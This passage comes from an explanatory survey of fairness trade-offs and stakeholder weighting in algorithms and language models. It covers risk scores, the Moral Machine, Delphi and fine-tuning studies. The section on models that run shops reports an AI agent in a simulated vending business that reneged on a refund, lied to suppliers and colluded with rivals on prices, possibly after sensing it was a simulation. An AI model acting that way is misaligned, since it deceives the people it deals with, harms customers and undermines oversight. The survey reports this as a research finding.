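| Share of the others who are wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% | 20% |

In the middle column, a flag means a 75% chance of rearrest in both groups. But among people who would not be rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. In the last column, flagging another 120 people in group B who would not be rearrested removes that difference. A flag then means a different chance of rearrest in each group, so a judge would need to know the defendant's group to interpret it.

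Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the conflict follows from an equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that would be rearrested, and PPV is the share of flagged people who would be rearrested. FNR is the share of people who would be rearrested that the algorithm fails to flag, and FPR is the share of everyone else that it flags. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of $p$, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. The algorithm could lower group A's FPR to 5% without changing the group's PPV, but it would then miss 85% of the people in that group who would be rearrested, compared with 40% in group B.

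In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If a risk tool's flags were correct equally often for both groups, and it missed the same share of those who were rearrested, this difference alone would make the share of non-rearrested defendants who were flagged about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is about 1.9, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

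*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that state a probability. It considers three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of rearrest in both groups, people who will be rearrested should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who won't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal rearrest rates or prediction is perfect, and all three can nearly hold only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. The proof also applies to human judges, so removing the algorithm would not remove the conflict.

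The designer therefore has to take a side, or choose a compromise that some people will reasonably call unfair. Both sides agree that race should not affect how a court treats people. Stanford researchers quoted in Issues in Science and Technology object that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. ProPublica's side can answer that a person who would have stayed out of trouble should not face a higher risk of jail because of how often other people are arrested.

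It is mathematically possible to reduce the conflict somewhat. Rearrest is only a record of what the police did, and it includes minor offences, so a score that predicts violent crime might show a smaller gap between groups. Wrong flags do most damage when they lead to jail and much less when they lead to extra help, so a court could use the score only to offer help. People who disagree about the right definition of fairness might still accept that use.

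### From what people think to what a machine should do

Someone has to choose between the definitions, and one obvious way is to ask the public. The largest attempt to do this for self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, the website whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used for their voting system. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. For example, a car could stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill three passengers, one of them a boy. The pairs varied in nine ways, including the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

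Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American cluster.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already taken a different view in 2017. Its rules, as summarised by iMOVE Australia, forbid a car in an unavoidable accident to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Germany's transport ministry adopted this ban. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but warn that they will have to explain themselves when a car sacrifices a child.

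Public opinion is less clear. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the website gave users no way to say that sex or age should not matter. They put simplified versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people.

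The Moral Machine's researchers replied that the new option had an unfair advantage because it was the only one that did not mention killing. When Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The Moral Machine's researchers also had data from 585,531 users who could set a slider for each preference, with equality in the middle. These users still favoured the young, but no longer favoured people of higher status. The sliders started from each user's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. The evidence against using sex or status is therefore fairly strong, but the public's view on age seems to depend on how researchers ask.

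Suppose a perfect survey found that most people want self-driving cars to spare the young. That would show that cars should do so only if they should follow the majority on this question. One reason to follow the majority is that people have to share the road with these cars and may refuse to buy or tolerate ones that offend them. Another is that a widely held view may reflect considerations that experts have missed.

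But a majority can be prejudiced. Moral Machine users showed some preference for saving executives over homeless people, and the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. If people value the poor less because they live with inequality, a car that follows their opinions would add to that inequality. Some rules, including the German one, are meant to protect people from others' opinions of them. Public opinion is more useful where such a rule leaves a question open. For example, the German commission did not settle whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and Awad and colleagues found strong support for saving more lives.

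### Delphi and its critics

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model, Delphi, to judge almost any everyday situation a user described, using a collection of 1.7 million judgements, many made by paid online workers. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as OK, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It predicted the recorded judgement in 92.8% of new cases. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% when given 30.

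These figures measure agreement with the people who supplied the judgements, and they are a weaker guide to contested questions. One of Delphi's sources deliberately excluded divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Delphi classified actions as good, bad or up to the individual with 80.4% accuracy. It was worse at identifying when people should decide for themselves than at telling bad actions from the rest.

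Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of what people think, without any claim about moral truth. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that a system that tells users "It's wrong" is already telling them how to behave. They noted that the workers who produced its source data, where details were available, were overwhelmingly white and American. A broader sample would not have satisfied them, because they also think that societies work out their ethics through argument and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. A model trained on average American opinion in the 1950s would have labelled marriage between Black and white people wrong and treated its defenders' views as errors in the data.

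In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defended Delphi as half of a larger method, based on the philosopher John Rawls's view that people should sometimes change their principles to fit their considered judgements and sometimes reject a common belief because it is unjust. Delphi supplies the judgements, and principles of justice would have to come from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues also argued that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so leaving morality out of their training does not make them neutral. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that millions of people already use chatbots as decision aids.

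Both points are good reasons to study how models judge, but they do not answer the objection to "It's wrong". A descriptive model could have shown users what share of a particular group of Americans disapproved, and left the moral judgement to the users.

### Acting when people disagree

Many algorithms have to act and cannot just report disagreement, as an adviser can. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues gave 106 students and professionals a problem in which a university had to assign 48 students to 48 places on ten optional courses. Those 48 students had rated how happy each course would make them. Participants chose among five algorithms. Two maximised total happiness, two first made the least happy student as happy as possible, and one let the students with the best grades choose first. One algorithm in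 each pair also gave extra weight to students with good grades.

The two algorithms that protected the least happy student received 77% of the choices, so majority rule would work well on that point. It gives everyone's opinion the same weight and produces a rule most people can accept. But participants split about evenly on whether grades should count, and long discussions in three focus groups did not bring them closer. Following a bare majority on grades would impose a rule that almost half of the people think is unfair.

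The university could instead represent both views, for example by counting grades in half of its decisions. Students with identical grades and wishes would then be treated differently by chance, which both sides would probably dislike more than losing the vote. Representing a range of views makes more sense for a system that gives advice, because it lets users see that a question is open. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

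*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the operator choose whose views count. The system learns to predict how each of many individual raters would judge an online comment. A moderator then specifies the make-up of a jury, perhaps with extra seats for groups that often suffer harassment, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed. A major advantage is that the choice of judges is visible, whereas ordinary training hides it in the data. But a moderator can also choose jurors to get a particular verdict. And because the jurors are only predictions, they cannot hear each other's arguments or change their minds, as real jurors can.

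Stakeholders might also look for something they can all accept. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) uses logic to define such a middle ground. Each statement in it must follow from what at least one stakeholder has said and be compatible with each individual statement made by any of them. Suppose one person would save one adult and four children over two adults, three children and three dogs, while another would do the opposite. Both may accept that saving the first group is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without any dogs. The first person's view implies this, and the second person's view is compatible with it because they may have chosen their group for the dogs.

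This keeps the discussion going, but the agreement is about a different choice, so the car still has no instruction if the dogs are there. George and Ozaki also prove that a middle ground may not exist, and that any two different middle grounds contradict each other. Somebody would then have to choose between them. In Webb and colleagues' study, protecting the least happy student was more useful common ground because it ruled out three of the five algorithms, though it did not settle the question of grades.

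Declining to decide is attractive when a machine has no good basis for a judgement. A car does this if it ignores the age and sex of the people it might hit, and 89.9% of the participants in another of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred such a car to one that used personal features. But the car still hits someone, and if a court stops using risk scores, judges will still make the same trade-offs, perhaps less consistently and without anyone being able to measure them. Before an algorithm passes a case on, its designers need to know who or what will decide instead, and who benefits from that default.

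A fair procedure gives people who lose the argument a reason to accept the result. One example is Germany's commission on automated driving, which Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* describes as a group of legal scholars, scientists, and industry and church representatives led by a former constitutional judge. Unlike a website that counts clicks, such a group can hear evidence and publish its reasons. People may still object to its membership. Even a careful procedure can reach an unjust result, so procedures need limits such as basic rights.

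It should also allow people to reopen the question. Gallie warned that people who are told a dispute can never end may lose hope of persuading their opponents and turn to force. People who have lost a decision have more reason to keep arguing peacefully if the rule comes up for review.

### What public consultations have changed

AI developers have tried procedures of this kind on their own models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants could propose principles and vote on those proposed by others. The researchers then trained a model on the principles that had broad support. About half of these overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.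 In tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models. The exercise showed that a cross-section of the public can write usable principles. But it did little to settle contested judgements, because selecting statements for broad support removes the questions on which people are most divided.

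OpenAI published a similar project in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to requests that raised questions of value, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, the company changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. The project went further than most of the participatory projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, because public input altered the objective itself. However, in both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, and participants could not force a change.

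### Principles for everyone or standards for a role

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should not try to find the true morality and build it into machines, because even if they found it, they would be imposing it on people who reasonably believe something else. He wanted principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair. These principles might come from the overlap between existing views, such as support for human rights, or from Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Gabriel also considered combining people's views by voting.

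These ideas work best for setting limits. A person who might turn out to be homeless would probably reject a car that spares executives first. Her view of the wage of 8.19 is harder to predict. If she most fears being a badly paid worker, she may want the highest wage, but if she is willing to take the average chance, she may not mind how the money is split. Philosophers have argued for decades about which attitude to risk is right behind this veil of ignorance.

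In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A patient's doctor, for instance, should advocate for that patient, while the official who allocates donated lungs should favour nobody. People who disagree about morality in general can often agree on what each of these jobs requires.

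Webb and colleagues' results fit this view. When the same participants allocated medical specialisms instead of optional courses, they moved clearly towards prioritising students with good grades, though their general ideas of fairness had presumably not changed. A single "fairness" setting learned from the first task would have misrepresented many of them in the second.

Roles help less when people disagree about what the role requires. Telling an algorithm to act as a good manager, for example, would reopen the argument between Friedman and Freeman. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave that to negotiation, which again raises Gabriel's question about fair terms. If the owners can walk away from the talks and the workers can't afford to, the standard they agree on may reflect the owners' ability to wait longer.

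## Language models that already rank stakeholders

An organisation that adopts a general-purpose language model usually skips such negotiations. The model already tends to favour some interests over others, because of the text it was trained on and the choices of the people who fine-tuned it. In *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain why a firm often has little say over this. Most employees use a chat window that gives them no way to retrain the model. The firm may not know which interests the model favours, and the developer may not know either if it never tested for this. People also tend to trust automated answers too much, so they may question a model's priorities less than a colleague's.

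### The weights behind a model's choices

Foster and Rawski measured these leanings in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that firms can download and retrain. They gave it 1,000 decisions about wages, prices or spending on benefits to society. Each had two to five options and listed every group's gain or loss in dollars. They then found the weights that made Llama's choices most probable, using their constant-elasticity formula and a version of the Bradley-Terry model for more than two options.

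They ran three studies. In one, the model got no description of a company. In another, its standing instructions gave it an industry and a goal that suited a profit-maximising firm, a firm that cares equally about everyone, or a non-profit. In the last, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each kind of firm on 10,000 decisions. The estimated weights were:

| | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
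|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No company described** | 34% | 38% | 13% | 15% |
| **Profit firm:** target | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Described in the prompt | 57% | 41% | 0% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| **Equal-weights firm:** target | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Described in the prompt | 34% | 42% | 11% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned | 23% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| **Non-profit:** target | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
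| Described in the prompt | 30% | 35% | 16% | 19% |
| Fine-tuned | 14% | 24% | 35% | 27% |

When no company was described, the model favoured employees and shareholders. It weighted a dollar to employees about three times as heavily as a dollar to equally well-off customers. A firm using this model to set prices would probably not expect this weighting.

Each method's error can be measured as the share of the total weight that would have to move to another group to reach the target. For the profit firm, this error falls from 66% with no description to 43% with a description and 27% after fine-tuning. For the non-profit, it falls from 34% to 30% and then 21%. For the equal-weights firm, the description raised the error slightly, from 22% to 26%, while fine-tuning cut it to 10%. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in all three cases, but it did not reproduce the formulas. Eight of the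 twelve fine-tuned weights differed from their targets by more than chance would explain.

The prompts were more direct than the word "description" suggests. Foster and Rawski's slides about the work show that the non-profit prompt instructed the model to prioritise only customers, employees and society, but shareholders still received 30% of the weight. The profit prompt instructed the model to explain why the option with the highest return to shareholders was best. In one case, the model instead recommended "a more balanced approach" that gave shareholders a "reasonable return".

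But the model may have had conflicting instructions. In Foster and Rawski's printed example for a profit-maximising chemical company, the message containing the options also includes the instruction "You must balance the welfare of your stakeholders". Their printed example from the study without a company likewise describes balancing stakeholders' interests as the organisation's goal. The first row of the table may therefore partly reflect the wording of the questions.

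The estimation method may also exaggerate the profit model's concern for employees. Foster and Rawski made the weights add up to one and included no separate number for how consistently the model chose. Under plain addition, moving a dollar from shareholders to employees changes an option's score by the difference between their weights. The formula can represent inconsistent choices only by bringing the two weights closer, so a model that favoured profit but made mistakes would be given too high a weight for employees. The version in the slides adds a number for consistency, which should help to separate mistakes from concern for employees.

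Weights that miss their target can still lead to the right decision. In the wage example, the weights from the profit prompt lead to a wage of 7.07, the same as a firm concerned only with shareholders would choose. A board should therefore check the decisions a model makes as well as its estimated weights.

### Side effects of training for profit

Fine-tuning on business decisions also changed the model's answers to questions that had nothing to do with wages or prices. In one, Foster and Rawski described a trolley heading for a box holding $10,000 of shareholders' profit. Pulling a lever would save the money but send the trolley towards two poorly performing employees who were tied up. The profit model chose to pull the lever in all 20 runs, while the original model and the other two fine-tuned models never did. The 20 answers are close to a single observation, because the researchers used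 a setting that makes a model answer almost the same way each time.

The training data could explain this result. The examples for the profit firm always favoured shareholders, regardless of the harm to others, and never included a case where a decent manager would refuse. A hard limit in the formula, or examples of such refusals, might have prevented it.

The personality tests are harder to interpret. Foster and Rawski gave each model a questionnaire on four antisocial traits 100 times. The profit model scored higher than the original on psychopathy, and the non-profit model scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. On a different questionnaire, described in their slides, the non-profit model looked much worse. Its agreement with a statement that it would not use flattery to get a raise fell from 4.82 to 1.98, and its agreement that it would like to live in an expensive neighbourhood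 rose from 1.06 to 3.73. The slides liken its answers to "dark triad" traits, which include the two it had scored lower on in the other test. Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, and some items, such as the one about neighbourhoods, don't apply to a language model. The contradictory results show that fine-tuning changed many unrelated answers, but they are poor evidence that it gave the model a good or bad character.

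The experiment used a small model in an invented market, which also limits what it can show. The model may have misread some of the figures or failed to compare five options properly, and much larger models might follow a profit instruction more closely. Every option came with exact consequences for four fixed groups, whereas a real manager has to guess the consequences and may not know who will be affected. Still, the experiment shows that a firm can measure how a model balances stakeholders' interests before using it, and that neither a prompt nor fine-tuning guarantees the balance the firm asked for.

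### How far a prompt can move a recommendation

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements makes the stronger claim that a developer's training limits the recommendations a model can give, and that better prompting cannot remove the limit. He calls the recommendations the model can still give its behavioural feasible set.

Suppose a model chooses option B with probability $p$ when a question is neutral, and $p$ is above one half. For a prompt to reverse the recommendation, it has to push that probability below one half. Park measures the size of this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The smallest change that could reverse the recommendation is

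$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{p}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr).$$

The result is in nats, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms. The threshold is about 0.51 nats if the model starts at 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%, so a model that almost always gives the same answer has much further to move than one with a moderate preference. The formula gives only this distance, not how far a prompt can actually move the model. That depends on the model's training, and an outsider can find it out only by trying different prompts.

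Park gave language models 20 business decisions. In each, option B fitted the values that developers say they train for, and option A served profit or convenience. For example, a firm could keep long-term contractors on their existing terms (A) or make them employees with benefits (B). He asked each question 50 times neutrally and 50 times under each of three pressures: demands from shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. He tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer's fine-tuning. He left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many questions.

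Before fine-tuning, Llama preferred B in only 10 of the 20 decisions, and pressure reversed that preference in 67% of trials. The other models preferred B in 19 or all 20, and pressure reversed them much less often:

| Type of decision | Llama, fine-tuned | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of third parties | 33% | 78% | 11% |
| Fairness | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Customers' autonomy | 11% | 33% | 0% |
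| Privacy | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Honesty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Physical safety | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All decisions | 9% | 25% | 2% |

Fine-tuning clearly changed Llama's initial answers, but it is less clear that it made the model much less responsive to pressure. In the decisions where the original Llama preferred B, it chose B 58% of the time on average, and pressure cut this to 43%. The fine-tuned model went from 92% to 82%. These are drops of 15 and 10 percentage points, but only the original model started close enough to 50% for such a drop to reverse many recommendations. The original model had also never learned to follow instructions, so it may have been partly guessing, and a manager would not want flexibility that comes from guessing.

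### Whether better prompting could help

Park's own results for GPT-5 mini are the best evidence against his conclusion. The model chose B every time in all 20 neutral questions, so its choices should have been very hard to change. In one case, a firm could keep renewing subscriptions automatically or let customers opt in. After two sentences about shareholders' demands, GPT-5 mini went from recommending the opt-in in all 50 answers to recommending it in just one. Even if its true starting probability was only 93%, Park's cautious estimate, that is a change of about 2.5 nats, nearly four times the reversal threshold.

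His prompts were also deliberately simple, applying pressure in a sentence or two and allowing only a one-letter answer. A real firm could explain its policy, the law and what it had already done for the people affected, and could let the model reason before answering. Claude Haiku's recommendations hardly ever changed, but the experiment can't show whether the model would have resisted good reasons as firmly as it resisted threats.

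*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether language models follow explicit instructions about values. It used everyday dilemmas in which opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. The prompt described one value and told the model to follow it even if it would otherwise recommend something else. Before any extra training, the models followed instructions for either value on most questions. One of them was GPT-4.1 mini, a finished commercial product, so a developer's training does not always prevent a clear prompt from working.

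They then fine-tuned the models towards one side only. The favoured side soon became the default, and the models gradually stopped following instructions to take the other. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 could hardly be steered on multiple-choice questions. It also usually failed to recognise which answer matched the opposing value, so not following instructions explains only a small part of the problem.

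This supports Park's idea that training can prevent a prompt from eliciting a view, although developers don't normally train a model on one side of a single dispute. A little more training on recognising which answer expressed which value raised Llama's ability to follow both sides from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its default. The recognition questions resembled the test instructions, which may account for some of the recovery. Still, a firm that can fine-tune its own model could use this kind of training, an option Park's argument leaves out.

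Limits on what prompting can change are also sometimes desirable. In another of Park's decisions, a firm can redesign its sales process to sell more add-ons to elderly customers, who often buy ones they don't need. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku never recommended this under any pressure. Customers would be glad of that, as would many shareholders. But if a developer made its model equally rigid about whether contractors should become employees, it would be settling a question on which reasonable firms disagree.

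Park's conclusion is therefore too general. Prompts can reverse many recommendations, but some models resist prompting on some subjects, and the buyer won't know which until it tests them. Broestl and colleagues add that a firm should not always want the model to agree with it. An assistant that only supports the firm's mission may also support the firm's mistakes. The researchers suggest that some assistants could support the mission, others challenge it, and others raise the views of stakeholders whom managers have overlooked.

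### Two rankings from the same model

Park also asked Llama to rank the claims of shareholders, customers, employees, communities and sustainability in eight situations, such as cutting costs or moving a factory. Each claim was a short request, and no dollar figures were given. Before fine-tuning, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After fine-tuning, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The same pattern appeared across all eight situations, so the developer's training seems to have changed the order.

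Foster and Rawski used the same fine-tuned version, and in their results customers had the lowest weight of all. The results most likely differ because the questions took different forms. Park's customers asked for things like good service, which most businesses would put near the top, while Foster and Rawski's gained a certain number of dollars. A firm that tested the model with one kind of question could be badly wrong about how it would answer the other.

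Park also concludes that fine-tuning replaced one bias with another and left the model about as far from balance as before. He gave each group points for its rank, averaged the points over all answers and added up the differences from equal shares, which came to 0.316 before fine-tuning and 0.300 after. But a model that ranks five groups in the same order every time scores 0.4, and one that ranks them at random scores about zero, so the measure cannot distinguish a model that gives weight to all five groups from one that ranks them at random.

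Park also did not test whether a prompt could make the ranking more balanced. By his formula, the minimum change needed for perfect balance is about 0.05 nats, a tenth of what it takes to reverse a 90% preference. This is only a lower bound, but it gives no reason to think balance is impossible.

### When training fixes a model's values

Firms inherit a model's priorities, which its developers may not have intended. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through the two usual stages of fine-tuning, in which a model first learns to imitate example answers and then learns which of two answers people prefer. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

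The imitation stage produced most of the change in the models' answers, and produced it early. One Llama model trained on real conversations with a chatbot became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, with most of that increase coming in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on artificial examples became more supportive instead. Both collections exist to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views, but 72% of the relevant answers in the real conversations were neutral, and 67% of those in the artificial examples were supportive.

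Training on two widely used sets of preference data then changed the models' answers much less, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in those sets differed more in style than in values. This stage still moved the share of supportive answers on three topics by between 1 and 27 points, depending on the topic and method. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers written to take opposite sides, one common method increased support for immigration by 53 points. Another, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, barely changed it.

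Preference training can also turn a slight advantage into a near-certainty. In the standard theory, as Dierking and colleagues explain, if answers on one side earn at least $\Delta$ more reward than answers on the other, training multiplies the odds in their favour by at least

$$e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ is larger the less the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose that two views are equally common at first and the difference in reward is 0.5. With $\beta = 2$, the favoured view appears in about 73% of answers, and with $\beta = 10$ it appears in more than 99%. A small majority among the people who rate answers could therefore produce a model that almost never expresses the minority's view unless someone asks for it.

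Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set a target for how often each view should appear and penalise the model for departing from it. They prove that the best solution changes only how often each view appears, not the mix of answers within it. In two early tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to the target while the model learned to favour one side of another value. Somebody still has to choose the target, which brings back the problem of dividing votes among groups.

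### Models and people allocating kidneys

A firm or hospital might accept a model's inherited priorities if they matched people's own. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had answered the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models nearly always agreed with the human majority when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed when the case required a trade-off.

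In one experiment, people and language models chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, but some combinations of heavy drinking and past cancer could outweigh a patient's youth. Two DeepSeek models followed a strict priority rule, always choosing the younger patient, and so did Llama 3.3, which always chose the lighter drinker. Most people also favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, so checking a model only for those preferences would not have revealed that it weighed the factors differently from people.

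The models' answers also varied less than people's. In a set of 14 cases, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, while the models gave their own less common answer in 0.2% to 6% of responses. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a crowd. But the lack of variation matters if a single model replaces many doctors who would have made different decisions. When Dickerson and colleagues gave the models the option of flipping a coin, most hardly ever used it, even in cases where people often did.

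Fine-tuning helped here too. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. That may be close to the best possible result, because people disagreed and the models did not know whose decision they were predicting. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, scored 78% on the same task. For a choice with so few features, a hospital could use the tree and read its rules.

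The models learned to express indecision, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person was undecided. A hospital that wanted a model to pass difficult cases to a doctor could not rely on the model's undecided answers to identify those cases.

### What developers say about competing interests

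The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. It compares a business that builds a product on Claude to a relatively trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should follow if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. The business may limit what Claude does for its customers but may not have Claude work against their basic interests, for instance by manipulating them or breaking consumer protection law. Under the constitution, when Claude's actions could harm other people, it should weigh considerations such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented.

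OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. These rules include limits meant to protect other people, which a business cannot switch off. The document also says a model should not pursue aims of its own, including raising revenue for OpenAI.

Both documents therefore give businesses a lot of control, with some protection for users and outsiders. They differ mainly in how they treat cases that no rule covers. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, which may help in unforeseen cases but is harder for a firm to predict. OpenAI's approach probably makes it clearer whose instruction takes priority, but it depends more on that instruction being good.

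Neither document specifies how much a dollar to employees should count relative to a dollar to shareholders. When a manager asks a chatbot what wage to pay, she is the user, and her workers and the firm's owners are not part of the conversation. The documents rule out some answers, such as an illegal wage, but otherwise leave the balance to her instructions or the model's training. The public-input exercises that both companies have run did not produce such weights either. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments show that training can give a model values that nobody wrote down.

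### Models that run shops

Prices are a good test of a model's priorities, because a higher price can benefit the owner at the customer's expense. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with two sellers and compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with two copies they had fine-tuned on simple economic games. One copy learned to maximise its own payoff. The other also gave weight to a rule associated with Immanuel Kant, that one should act as one would want everyone to act.

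When the prompt hinted at collusion, all three models charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and the Kantian copy charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested copy charged the competitive price, GPT-4o charged slightly more, and the Kantian copy charged much less. GPT-4o had been unusually cooperative in the economic games, but when two sellers cooperate on prices, their customers pay more. The Kantian copy treated customers better, though prices that far below the competitive level might put a real shop out of business.

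In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold some goods for less than they cost, so in this case it was the owner who needed protection.

By February 2026 the problem had reversed. Andon Labs reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had made more money than any other model the company had tested in a simulated year of running a vending machine business. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the final bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also lied to suppliers and, in a version with several competing machines, arranged with its rivals to keep prices up.

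Anthropic's constitution, published weeks earlier, says Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with. The model may have behaved worse because it seemed to detect that the business was a simulation, and its instructions put profit above everything else. But real owners also tell their managers to maximise profit, and usually expect them to understand that this does not include cheating customers. Before giving a model control of a shop, an owner could test it in a simulation with unhappy customers and check whether it paid the refunds it promised.

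## Telling a change of mind from noise

An owner who dislikes a model's priorities can train it on her own decisions, but this helps only if those decisions still reflect her views. People sometimes answer the same moral question differently a few days later. The change may be legitimate, because the person has reconsidered or learned from experience, or arbitrary, because she was tired or distracted. An algorithm that learns from her should follow a legitimate change and ignore an arbitrary one, but both can produce the same record of choices.

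### Asking the same person again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held up to ten sessions over two weeks, asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

People gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 90% of the time on the pairs that divided the group most. Accidental selections don't explain the difference. The larger of the two studies, with 52 people, asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. They changed their answers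 most when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

People can answer close calls like these inconsistently without changing their minds, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts some inconsistency when a person values two options almost equally. The heart transplant survey used close calls because they reveal the most about a person's weights, so it probably relied on the kind of question that people answer least consistently.

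Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement could come from imprecise fitting rather than changed views, because a model fitted to 60 answers is never exact. When the researchers simulated someone who applied a fixed list of priorities without mistakes, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement could therefore arise even if people answered consistently.

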